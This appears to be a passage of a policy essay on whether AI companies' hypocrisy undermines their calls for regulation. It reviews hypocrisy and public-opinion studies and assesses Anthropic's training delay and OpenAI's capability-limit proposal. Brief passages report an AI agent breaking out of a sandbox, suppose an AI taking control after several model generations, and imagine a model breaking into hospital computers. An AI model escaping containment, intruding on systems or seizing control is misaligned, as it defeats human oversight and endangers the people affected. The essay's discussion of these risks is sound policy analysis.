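The people who dismiss the companies' warnings may also have something to gain. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) studied the reaction on Twitter after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and Amodei published his essay. Johnston identified nine lines of attack from more than 10,000 posts, such as calling people who worry about AI a "doomer cult", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law can replace regulation. Much of the material came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working on the industry's behalf. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that political work.

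Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also trying to spread the warnings and deserve scepticism too. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the political left simply regard the fears as hype. Johnston chose accounts that were already promoting the backlash, so the study can't show how common industry ties are among people who doubt the warnings.

An investor who expects to lose money from regulation would probably call the fear of AI exaggerated whether or not it was. His claim therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the senator's estimate should stay near 40%. She also shouldn't raise it if she learns that industry money funds an anti-regulation campaign, because that is no more evidence that AI is dangerous than Anthropic's hopes of profit are evidence that it is safe. The campaign's argument about liability law may still be good,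 and she can assess it without knowing who paid for it.

Critics have interests too. An organisation that exists to warn about AI would have trouble raising money if everyone stopped worrying, and someone whose job is to scrutinise AI companies will usually find something to complain about. So the fact that Nathan Calvin found fault with Anthropic is not very informative. Amodei's admission that the company should have handled three of Calvin's nine points better is much more informative, because he had every reason to deny it, and the senator can believe those three points without trusting Calvin at all.

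She can also ask how hard it was for a critic to speak. Zarkesh criticised a former employer and former colleagues, which is usually less comfortable than criticising a competitor. And she can ask whether a critic is consistent. Someone who calls Amodei a phony but doesn't complain about Musk, who endorsed the slowdown without promising anything, probably has some other objection to Amodei.

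## How audiences respond to hypocritical advocates

Even a legislator who judges a company's argument separately from its conduct has to answer to voters, who may not make that distinction. Voters who hear that a company is racing to build AI while asking for limits on it might trust the company less, decide that it has no business asking, or turn against the limits themselves. Only the last reaction harms the company's cause. Psychologists and political scientists have measured all three, though often with questions that don't distinguish between them and mostly on subjects other than AI.

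### The climate researcher's energy bill

The best evidence on whether an advocate's conduct affects support for a policy comes from Attari, Krantz and Weber's *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019). They asked 3,646 American adults to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher. He urges the audience to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport, and then argues for one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member asks how much energy he uses. In one version he has a modest home, a low energy bill and efficient appliances. In the other he has a large home and a high energy bill, and has not got round to buying efficient appliances.

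Attari and colleagues asked participants to rate six statements about the researcher and combined the ratings into a credibility score from −1 to +1. The frugal researcher scored +0.51 and the wasteful one +0.07. In a similar experiment in 2016, the same team found scores of +0.55 and 0.00.

Support for the researcher's policy fell much less than his credibility did. On a five-point scale, support was about 0.2 points lower for five of the six policies when he was wasteful. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the gap was only 0.07, which could easily be chance. His credibility fell by about 22% of the length of its scale, and support for his policy fell by about 5%.

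Even the fall in credibility may exaggerate how far people stopped believing him. One of the six statements used to score it was that his behaviour matched his advice, and participants had just read that it didn't. A swing from strong agreement to strong disagreement on that statement alone would have lowered the score by 0.33. Only some of the other statements are about whether to take his word, such as one about trusting his authority on climate science.

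Attari and colleagues also report that, among people who heard about the carbon tax, 26 of the 34 who found the researcher least credible opposed the tax, while 69 of the 81 who found him most credible supported it. But the study did not randomly assign people to these groups, as it did to the house they read about. People who already hated carbon taxes may well have rated the researcher less credible for proposing one, especially since the survey asked about the tax first. The 0.2-point difference, though less dramatic, is the better measure of the effect of his hypocrisy.

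The wasteful researcher also made people less willing to save energy themselves, an effect Attari and colleagues describe as enormous. It makes sense that his conduct would matter more for personal habits than for policy. Like the diet book writer's conduct, it is some evidence of how hard his advice is to follow, but it has little bearing on whether a carbon tax would work. An AI company asking for a law is like the researcher advocating a carbon tax, where his hypocrisy did less damage.

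In a further experiment with 1,772 people, the researcher had once been wasteful but had changed his habits. Participants found him about as credible as someone with a small carbon footprint. Partial reform was enough. In one version, he had only installed efficient light bulbs and adjusted his thermostat, and he still lived in his large house. This experiment did not measure support for policies.

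In Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect*, the researchers recall their surprise that these audiences minded wasted energy at home more than flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flights as part of the job. The public might likewise excuse racing as part of running an AI company, but that would not show that racing deserves to be excused.

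The participants were also younger, better educated and more liberal than the average American, and the survey recorded their answers immediately after they read a story. It is unknown whether, six months later, the researcher's heating bill would still make a voter less supportive of a carbon tax.

### Asking people about standing

None of these surveys measured whether people thought the researcher had a right to give his talk. Ghezae, Yang and Yu, in *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, studied that sort of question in five experiments with 1,316 Americans. In one of their stories, Mark tells his coworker James that he sometimes hits his dog out of frustration, and James blames him. Depending on the version, James never hits his own dog, sometimes hits it, or has no dog. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how legitimate and appropriate James's blame was, and how much they agreed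 that he was the right person to give it.

The experiment used this story and a similar one about cheating on a partner, with 211 participants in all. Participants rated a blamer's standing 49 points lower if he had done the same thing himself than if he had behaved well, and 44 points lower than if he had never been in the situation. They also expected the hypocrite's blame to be 21 to 28 points less effective. But they thought the person being blamed had behaved just as badly in every version, with average ratings between 84 and 90.

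That fits poorly with Yaure's view that a challenge to standing is really a question about whether the blame is accurate or proportionate, at least as a description of how people think. The participants had no doubt that the blame was accurate, though the ratings don't rule out that they thought it was disproportionate.

The man with no dog did nearly as well as the kind owner. People seem to grant everyone the standing to blame someone for an obvious wrong until they learn something that disqualifies the critic. So a research group that has never built an AI model probably doesn't need a record of restraint before the public will grant it the standing to criticise AI companies.

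People also hold unrelated faults against an accuser. In another experiment, with 213 participants, a chef ignored a customer's request for very little salt. When another chef blamed him, participants rated the blamer's standing 30 points lower if he had once done the same than if he had been careful. When the headwaiter blamed him, they rated the headwaiter's standing 18 points lower if he was always rude to customers than if he worked hard to please them. This is a mild version of the standard in John's Gospel, where any sin disqualifies an accuser. The public might therefore be less willing to hear a company criticise a rival's safety tests if that company had mistreated its staff.

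Ghezae and colleagues interpret their results as supporting the idea that standing depends on commitment to the norm. But James, who hits his dog and blames Mark for hitting his, is also making an exception for himself, so the moral equality account predicts the same ratings. The ratings are good evidence that ordinary people, and not only philosophers, think hypocrites lose something. They can't show that Mark is entitled to ignore James, because most people might be wrong about that, as they have been about other moral questions.

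Effron and Miller (2015), in *Do as I say, not as I've done*, found in a series of experiments that people who advised others against a misdeed they had committed themselves seemed less hypocritical and self-righteous if they had suffered for it. Observers also thought they had more right to give the advice, and the people they advised were less angry. Yul Brynner's posthumous commercial against smoking is an extreme case. By this reasoning, an AI company that had lost a fortune through an accident with its own model would get a more sympathetic hearing than one about to sell shares. AI companies, however, have mostly prospered by racing each other.

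Effron and Miller also found that concerns about having the right to give advice differ from concerns about being persuasive. A listener may resent being lectured by a reformed thief but still take his advice to lock her doors.

In *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied attitudes to lying in six experiments with 3,545 participants. They concluded that people can judge a speaker more harshly for admitting that lying is sometimes acceptable than for condemning all lies and telling some anyway. If people judge AI companies similarly, Amodei might have done better with the public by condemning all racing and continuing to race than by explaining why he races while asking for limits on everyone. That doesn't mean he should have done so, because a company that tailored its statements to these reactions would give legislators less accurate information about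 what it believes.

### When the accused answers back

In politics, people usually learn of an advocate's hypocrisy from someone with a reason to point it out. In 2021, political scientists tested the effect of such accusations on 2,452 American adults, using stories set in 2027. In the stories, a foreign government secretly funds a candidate in a French election or mistreats refugees, and the United States condemns it and threatens punishment. The foreign government then makes no comment, denies the charge, or replies that the United States has done wrong too, a claim that independent fact-checkers confirm.

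When the foreign government cited a recent, similar American misdeed, approval of the American criticism was 18 percentage points lower than when the government made no comment, and support for sanctions was 10 points lower. If the similar misdeed was decades old, the drops were 13 and 9 points. If the government cited an unrelated misdeed, the torture of suspected terrorists, approval fell by 7 points and support for sanctions did not clearly change. These audiences were roughly applying Aikin's conditions that a hypocrite's conduct must be close in time and in similar circumstances.

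The reply had about the same effect whether it came from Germany, an ally, or Russia, an adversary. Critics whom the public distrusts may be able to do AI companies just as much damage as trusted critics, provided their claims about the companies are true and easy to check.

A 10-point fall in support for sanctions looks worse for the cause than the climate researcher's 0.2 points, although the scales are too different to compare exactly. One likely reason is that America would have imposed the sanctions itself. People who decided that it had no right to judge others would not want it to punish them. A company that asks for an AI law is not asking to enforce it, so doubts about the company are less of a reason to oppose the law. The effect on support for an AI law may therefore be closer to that in the climate study, unless voters suspect that the company will end up in charge.

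The political scientists also estimated that about 32% of the fall in approval of the criticism came from doubts that America was sincerely committed to democracy or human rights, and about 12% from doubts that it was the right country to police others. These estimates depend on strong assumptions about what causes what, but they suggest that people who ask "Who are you to talk?" often mean that they don't believe the speaker cares.

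A second experiment, on 3,200 adults in January 2022, tested ways for America to answer the charge of hypocrisy. On refugees, admitting the fault and describing improvements won back 11 points of approval, and pointing to a generous overall record won back 8. Calling the charge a distraction did not help. On election interference, no answer made a clear difference.

### Distrusted companies, popular rules

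Unlike the climate researcher, who began with a good reputation, AI companies begin with a poor one. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in February 2026, the same share as in 2024. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

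People are also suspicious of the companies' calls for regulation. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the rules that AI companies had proposed. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% thought both motives counted equally, and 33% weren't sure.

Yet most of the same respondents supported rules like the ones Amodei had just asked for. 89% wanted outside evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before release, and 81% wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that posed a risk. Since only 12% opposed outside review, at least 31% of all respondents, or nearly three-quarters of the suspicious group, must have supported it while believing that the companies' proposals were self-serving. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties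 agree on?* (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans backed the federal power to block risky systems.

These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. The questions about rules did not offer "not sure" as an answer, and respondents answered them before the survey mentioned that AI companies had proposed any rules, so some may never have connected the rules with the companies. But people who had to choose between policies also favoured regulation. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and the option of no regulation lost every comparison.

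Voters don't have much faith in the government either. Pew Research Center found that 67% had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats that share rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, and among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%, so some of this distrust must reflect who was in the White House. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies.

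Distrust of AI companies could help the case for regulating them. Voters who hear Anthropic called hypocritical may conclude that it is reckless, which gives them a reason to want inspectors inside it. They may instead conclude that Anthropic is only pretending to be afraid, and decide that AI is not very dangerous and nobody needs inspecting. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) tested whether people who trust AI companies are less supportive of strong regulation. Once the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was, trust in the companies no longer had a significant effect. Trust may matter mainly because it changes how dangerous AI seems. If so, the effect of the hypocrisy charge depends on which conclusion voters draw.

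The companies' warnings may not have influenced the public much to begin with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that warnings from prominent figures have increased public interest in regulating AI, even though the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of human extinction drew wide attention. If few voters support regulation because Amodei asked for it, his participation in the AI race will do little to reduce that support.

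### An experiment on who is asking

Surveys can show that people distrust the companies and want the rules, but only an experiment can show how their support would change if they learned that a company racing to build AI had asked for them. Verasight ran a related experiment on a bill that would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 69% among people who read that "a Senator" had proposed it and 64% among those who read that Bernie Sanders had. With about 840 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from zero to ten points. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. A sponsor's name can evidently put off people who dislike him, but the experiment didn't test the effect of hypocrisy, because Sanders doesn't run an AI company.

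Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that varied whether information about AI's risks came from scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources. The experiment did not vary who called for regulation, and no known experiment varies both that and whether the caller is racing to develop AI.

Such an experiment would not be difficult. Everyone would read about the same bill, which requires outside testing of powerful models and lets the government block dangerous ones. Chance would decide who had proposed it:

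1. an unnamed group
2. a research organisation that builds no AI
3. an AI company that has stopped training more powerful models
4. an AI company that is still racing
5. an AI company that is still racing and says it would slow down if its rivals had to

Comparing responses to the racing company and the one that has stopped would show how much hypocrisy hurts a company, because both are AI companies with a business interest in the rules. Comparing the company that has stopped with the research organisation would show how much people mind a proposal from the industry, even when its author is consistent. Adding the company that explains itself would test whether the public accepts the train robbery passenger's excuse. The companies should be invented so that opinions of Amodei or Musk don't affect the answers. Repeating the study with real names could show how much those opinions matter.

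Each participant would then answer separate questions about trust, standing and policy: whether they would believe the group if it reported that an AI model had broken into a hospital's computers, whether the group is entitled to ask for this law, and whether Congress should pass it. The answers should include "not sure", and the order of the questions should vary, so that questions that may annoy people with the company don't always come before the one about the bill. Participants should also say how dangerous they think AI is. If hypocrisy lowered support for the bill, their answers would help show whether people had concluded that the danger was exaggerated.

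The experiment would need to be fairly large because the effect on policy may be small. Judging by how much answers varied in the climate study, each version would need about 1,150 readers to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 on a five-point scale. Five versions would need about 5,750 readers.

Another set of participants could read that the racing company had blamed a rival for racing, or had asked for an exemption from the bill. If ordinary people, like philosophers, distinguish blaming from proposing, the company's racing should damage its standing more when it blames a rival than when it proposes a rule for everyone. Recruiting legislators' staff would also be useful. Attari and colleagues cite evidence that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion, so a reaction that is rare among voters could still matter if it is common among the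 people who draft bills.

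## What a company can do to regain standing or credibility

A company that has been hypocritical can regain standing by publicly admitting its fault and saying that it deserves the same penalty as the competitors it criticises. They can then no longer dismiss its complaints as hypocrisy. But remorse doesn't show that the company has fixed the problem. Letting outsiders inspect its practices gives them a better reason to trust it, even if it shows no remorse. Similarly, if a restaurant owner complains about a neighbour's filthy kitchen and is then found to have mice, he can reassure diners more by letting them see his own kitchen than by apologising.

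Neither the apology nor the glass wall affects whether the council should inspect every kitchen in town. Similarly, an AI company can repair its standing or its credibility without making the argument for regulating AI any better or worse.

### Admitting fault

According to Fritz and Miller, hypocrites lack standing only while they are disposed to blame others but not themselves. They regain it when they recognise the fault and become as ready to blame themselves as anyone else, or more gradually as their character improves. They don't have to stop misbehaving first. In their example, Nina lies out of weakness of will and feels awful every time, so she is not a hypocrite when she blames other liars.

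On this account, Anthropic could regain the right to reproach OpenAI for racing by judging its own racing just as harshly, even if it kept racing. A single apology would not be enough, though. Fritz and Miller discuss Joe, who normally excuses his own lies but once, when drunk and emotional, confesses to one with sincere guilt. They are inclined to think he is still a hypocrite about lying, just as a glass that survives one fall is still fragile.

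They also think a serious fault can take more effort to own up to than a small one. Someone who cheated on a spelling quiz needs only a little self-blame, while a murderer needs a great deal. If racing is as dangerous as Amodei says, a sentence of regret in an essay would be far from enough.

Fritz and Miller also require that a company actually have a good reason to treat itself differently, not just believe that it does. Anthropic excuses its own racing because it thinks a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer. If it is wrong, its sincerity won't restore its standing. It could instead excuse its rivals as readily as it excuses itself, but then it would have no grounds to reproach them.

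A company also has to repair its standing one norm at a time. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic handled its letter to Congress badly, which helps if he wants to criticise a rival for misleading Congress. It doesn't help if he wants to criticise a rival for racing, because he has not conceded that racing is a fault.

On the commitment account, Todd also requires blamers to have at least some motivation to act on the value they invoke. Nina probably qualifies, because she wants to stop lying. A company that sincerely confessed every few months to racing, but never slowed down, might satisfy Fritz and Miller but not Todd. Its belief that racing is wrong would have to affect what it did, for example by leading it to hold back a model it could have sold. Todd never settled how much motivation is enough, so it is hard to say whether a delay of a few weeks would qualify.

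### Acts that are costly or easy to check

Outsiders can't see whether a company is disposed to blame itself. A heartfelt apology may read just like one from the public relations department, so an apology should barely change a senator's estimate of whether the company is sincere. She learns more when the company does something an insincere company probably wouldn't do, because it would have to give up too much or because somebody would catch it cheating.

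A company that restrains itself when its competitors don't can lose revenue and part of its lead. Letting in outside evaluators may cost little, but it makes false statements risky for the company if the evaluators can examine whatever they choose and publish what they find. A company's support for a rule is good evidence of its sincerity when the rule would hurt the company, as when the trawler owner with the biggest nets asks for a limit on net size.

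A company can also promise publicly to stop if its rivals do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In an invented example, a company might score everyone racing at 2, everyone slowing down at 3, and slowing down alone at 1.

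Whether the company's promise to stop is believable then depends on how much it would value racing while everyone else slows down. If it values that at 4, more than it values everyone stopping, it will promise to stop, wait for its rivals to do so, and then publicly break its promise by carrying on. But a company that is really afraid of the technology might value racing alone at only 2.5, less than everyone stopping, because the danger would reduce the benefit of winning. It would prefer to keep its promise, so it can make one easily.

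A company's promise to stop if its rivals stop can help it regain standing or credibility only if the rivals might stop and somebody can check whether each company has stopped. A company that is certain its rivals will never stop risks nothing by making this promise.

### What Amodei announced on 30 November

Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the second part of Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In it, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, harder to steal. Amodei says that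 no safety or security incident prompted the decision, in a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes two further measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Some news reports conflated these measures with the training delay, which concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. The two measures restrict models Anthropic has already built.

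Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

The essay then proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and must publicly disclose serious incidents.
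2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company must give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. Companies must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. Government must be able to pace the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until safeguards catch up.

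Amodei is open to both methods of pacing but prefers blocking models, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

Amodei's November proposals would affect Anthropic more than the ones he made in June, which let the government block only the release of a model. A company could still have trained more powerful models and used them internally. The November proposals would let the government block internal training and use as well, through an administrative process that Amodei wants well defined so that officials can't act arbitrarily.

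### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project's median estimate for the training delay is only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. When training starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers learned in December.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. Lifland's group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants to require of everyone would delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these figures are very uncertain.

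Häggström (2026) makes a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It assumes that Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of Claude, and that nobody makes any progress during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days. In September, Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

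### How much the measures cost

The estimate of two or three days measures what the public gains from the training delay, not what Anthropic gave up. A sacrifice can show sincerity even when it achieves little. For example, a man who spends his life savings on a lawsuit that delays a motorway by a week has still shown that he opposes it.

Anthropic arguably gave up a good deal. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it, although a company that keeps researching probably loses less than six weeks of its lead. It also earns nothing from finished models while it holds them back.

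The estimate also leaves out the reassigned staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post cites these moves as a reason to see the announcement as more than a delay.

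Investors, however, did not seem to mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's trading is weak evidence, but the rise makes it harder to describe the measures as a painful sacrifice.

Another commenter wonders whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Someone replies that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing. The outside evaluators inside Anthropic are a better safeguard. They now include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that their access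 would be permanent. They could compare the training schedules from before and after the announcement, and count how many people changed jobs. But Anthropic would have to let them, and it stopped METR's earlier attempt to see how it divides its computing power.

Anthropic also had reasons to announce something whether or not it was sincere. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, days after the Center for AI Safety stated that the company was not safe. Suppose that under this pressure a sincere company would take such measures with probability 0.6 and an insincere one with probability 0.3. A senator who thought the two equally likely should then raise her confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 67%. If the evaluators confirmed that the delay had disrupted Anthropic's plans, she could lower her estimate for an insincere company below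 0.3 and become more confident that Anthropic was sincere.

Amodei's theory of the race to the top complicates this reasoning. He says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, responsible conduct helps Anthropic attract staff and sometimes customers, so it is less of a sacrifice and weaker evidence of sincerity. The public may not care, since a safety practice protects people just as well when companies adopt it for their own benefit. But Amodei can't cite the same practice both as proof that Anthropic accepts losses and as a successful way to recruit.

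### The proposal from Altman and Brockman

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that they think every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment.

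They propose that the companies agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that each company be required to show its safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold of capability. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

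The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the ability to monitor a model could be a demanding test if somebody other than the developer applied it. But a company that had no intention of slowing down could have published the same proposal. Until someone names a number, nobody can tell whether the limit would hurt OpenAI, so the company's support is not yet evidence of sincerity.

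OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for training, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". In July, according to Axios, Altman also said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Pausing in response to such incidents doesn't show much restraint, though a truly reckless company might have kept going. Anthropic's delay shows more restraint if, as Amodei says, no incident forced it. To judge how much OpenAI gave up, outsiders would have to know what it stopped and for how long. The oversight that Altman promised in September could help establish this.

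### How repairs fail

A promise with a vague condition is easy to keep. Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether its beliefs had changed, and a company with a lot of money at stake may be slow to change its mind. The 14-day wait is more precise, but Anthropic will still decide which models advance the frontier and which research is aimed at improving capabilities. Some safety research also makes models more useful, so it could be classified either way. It would be much easier to hold Anthropic to a promise that it would stop training within a week of its outside evaluators reporting that they could no longer monitor a model.

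A company may also offer a sacrifice that its rivals would mostly bear. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that held every company to the same pace might preserve its lead. Amodei's preference for blocking models that lack safeguards raises a similar doubt, because a company that believes it is best at safety will expect its models to pass first. A limit on computing power for research would be less likely to favour such a company. Lifland's group prefers this limit, arguing that the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about which models to block. Amodei may be right that his method gives companies better incentives, but his support for it is weak evidence that he is willing to bear a loss.

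Anthropic could give stronger evidence of its sincerity by making a conditional promise about the waiting period. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted 14 days for Anthropic. According to Häggström, Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks this is indefensible, since anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Even someone who excuses Amodei from acting without those guarantees can ask him for the promise. He could name the rivals, say what they would have to do and who would verify it, and commit Anthropic to the full 90 days from the date they agreed. If Anthropic means what it says, it would give up little by doing this.

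Even a clear promise may not last. In 2026, Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy a promise to slow down or stop even if other companies didn't. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

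Even someone who accepts Amodei's defence that Anthropic needed flexibility should give its later promises less weight. A promise to stop even if competitors don't matters most when competition makes it hard to keep, and competition had become intense by the time Anthropic withdrew its promise. The 14-day wait is even easier to abandon, because Amodei called it an experiment and could end it without breaking his word. The senator can rely more on what Anthropic has already done, because a completed delay, such as six weeks without a new model, can't be undone.

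Anthropic could make its next promise harder to withdraw by authorising the evaluators to announce any breach, or by signing a contract that requires it to pay a large sum if it cuts a waiting period short. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the new measures over time. A law would bind the company more firmly than any of these, because Anthropic could not repeal it alone, and the abandoned promise gives Anthropic a good reason to ask for one. A gambler who has broken several resolutions to quit may ask casinos to bar him, and they should not refuse because he gambled recently.
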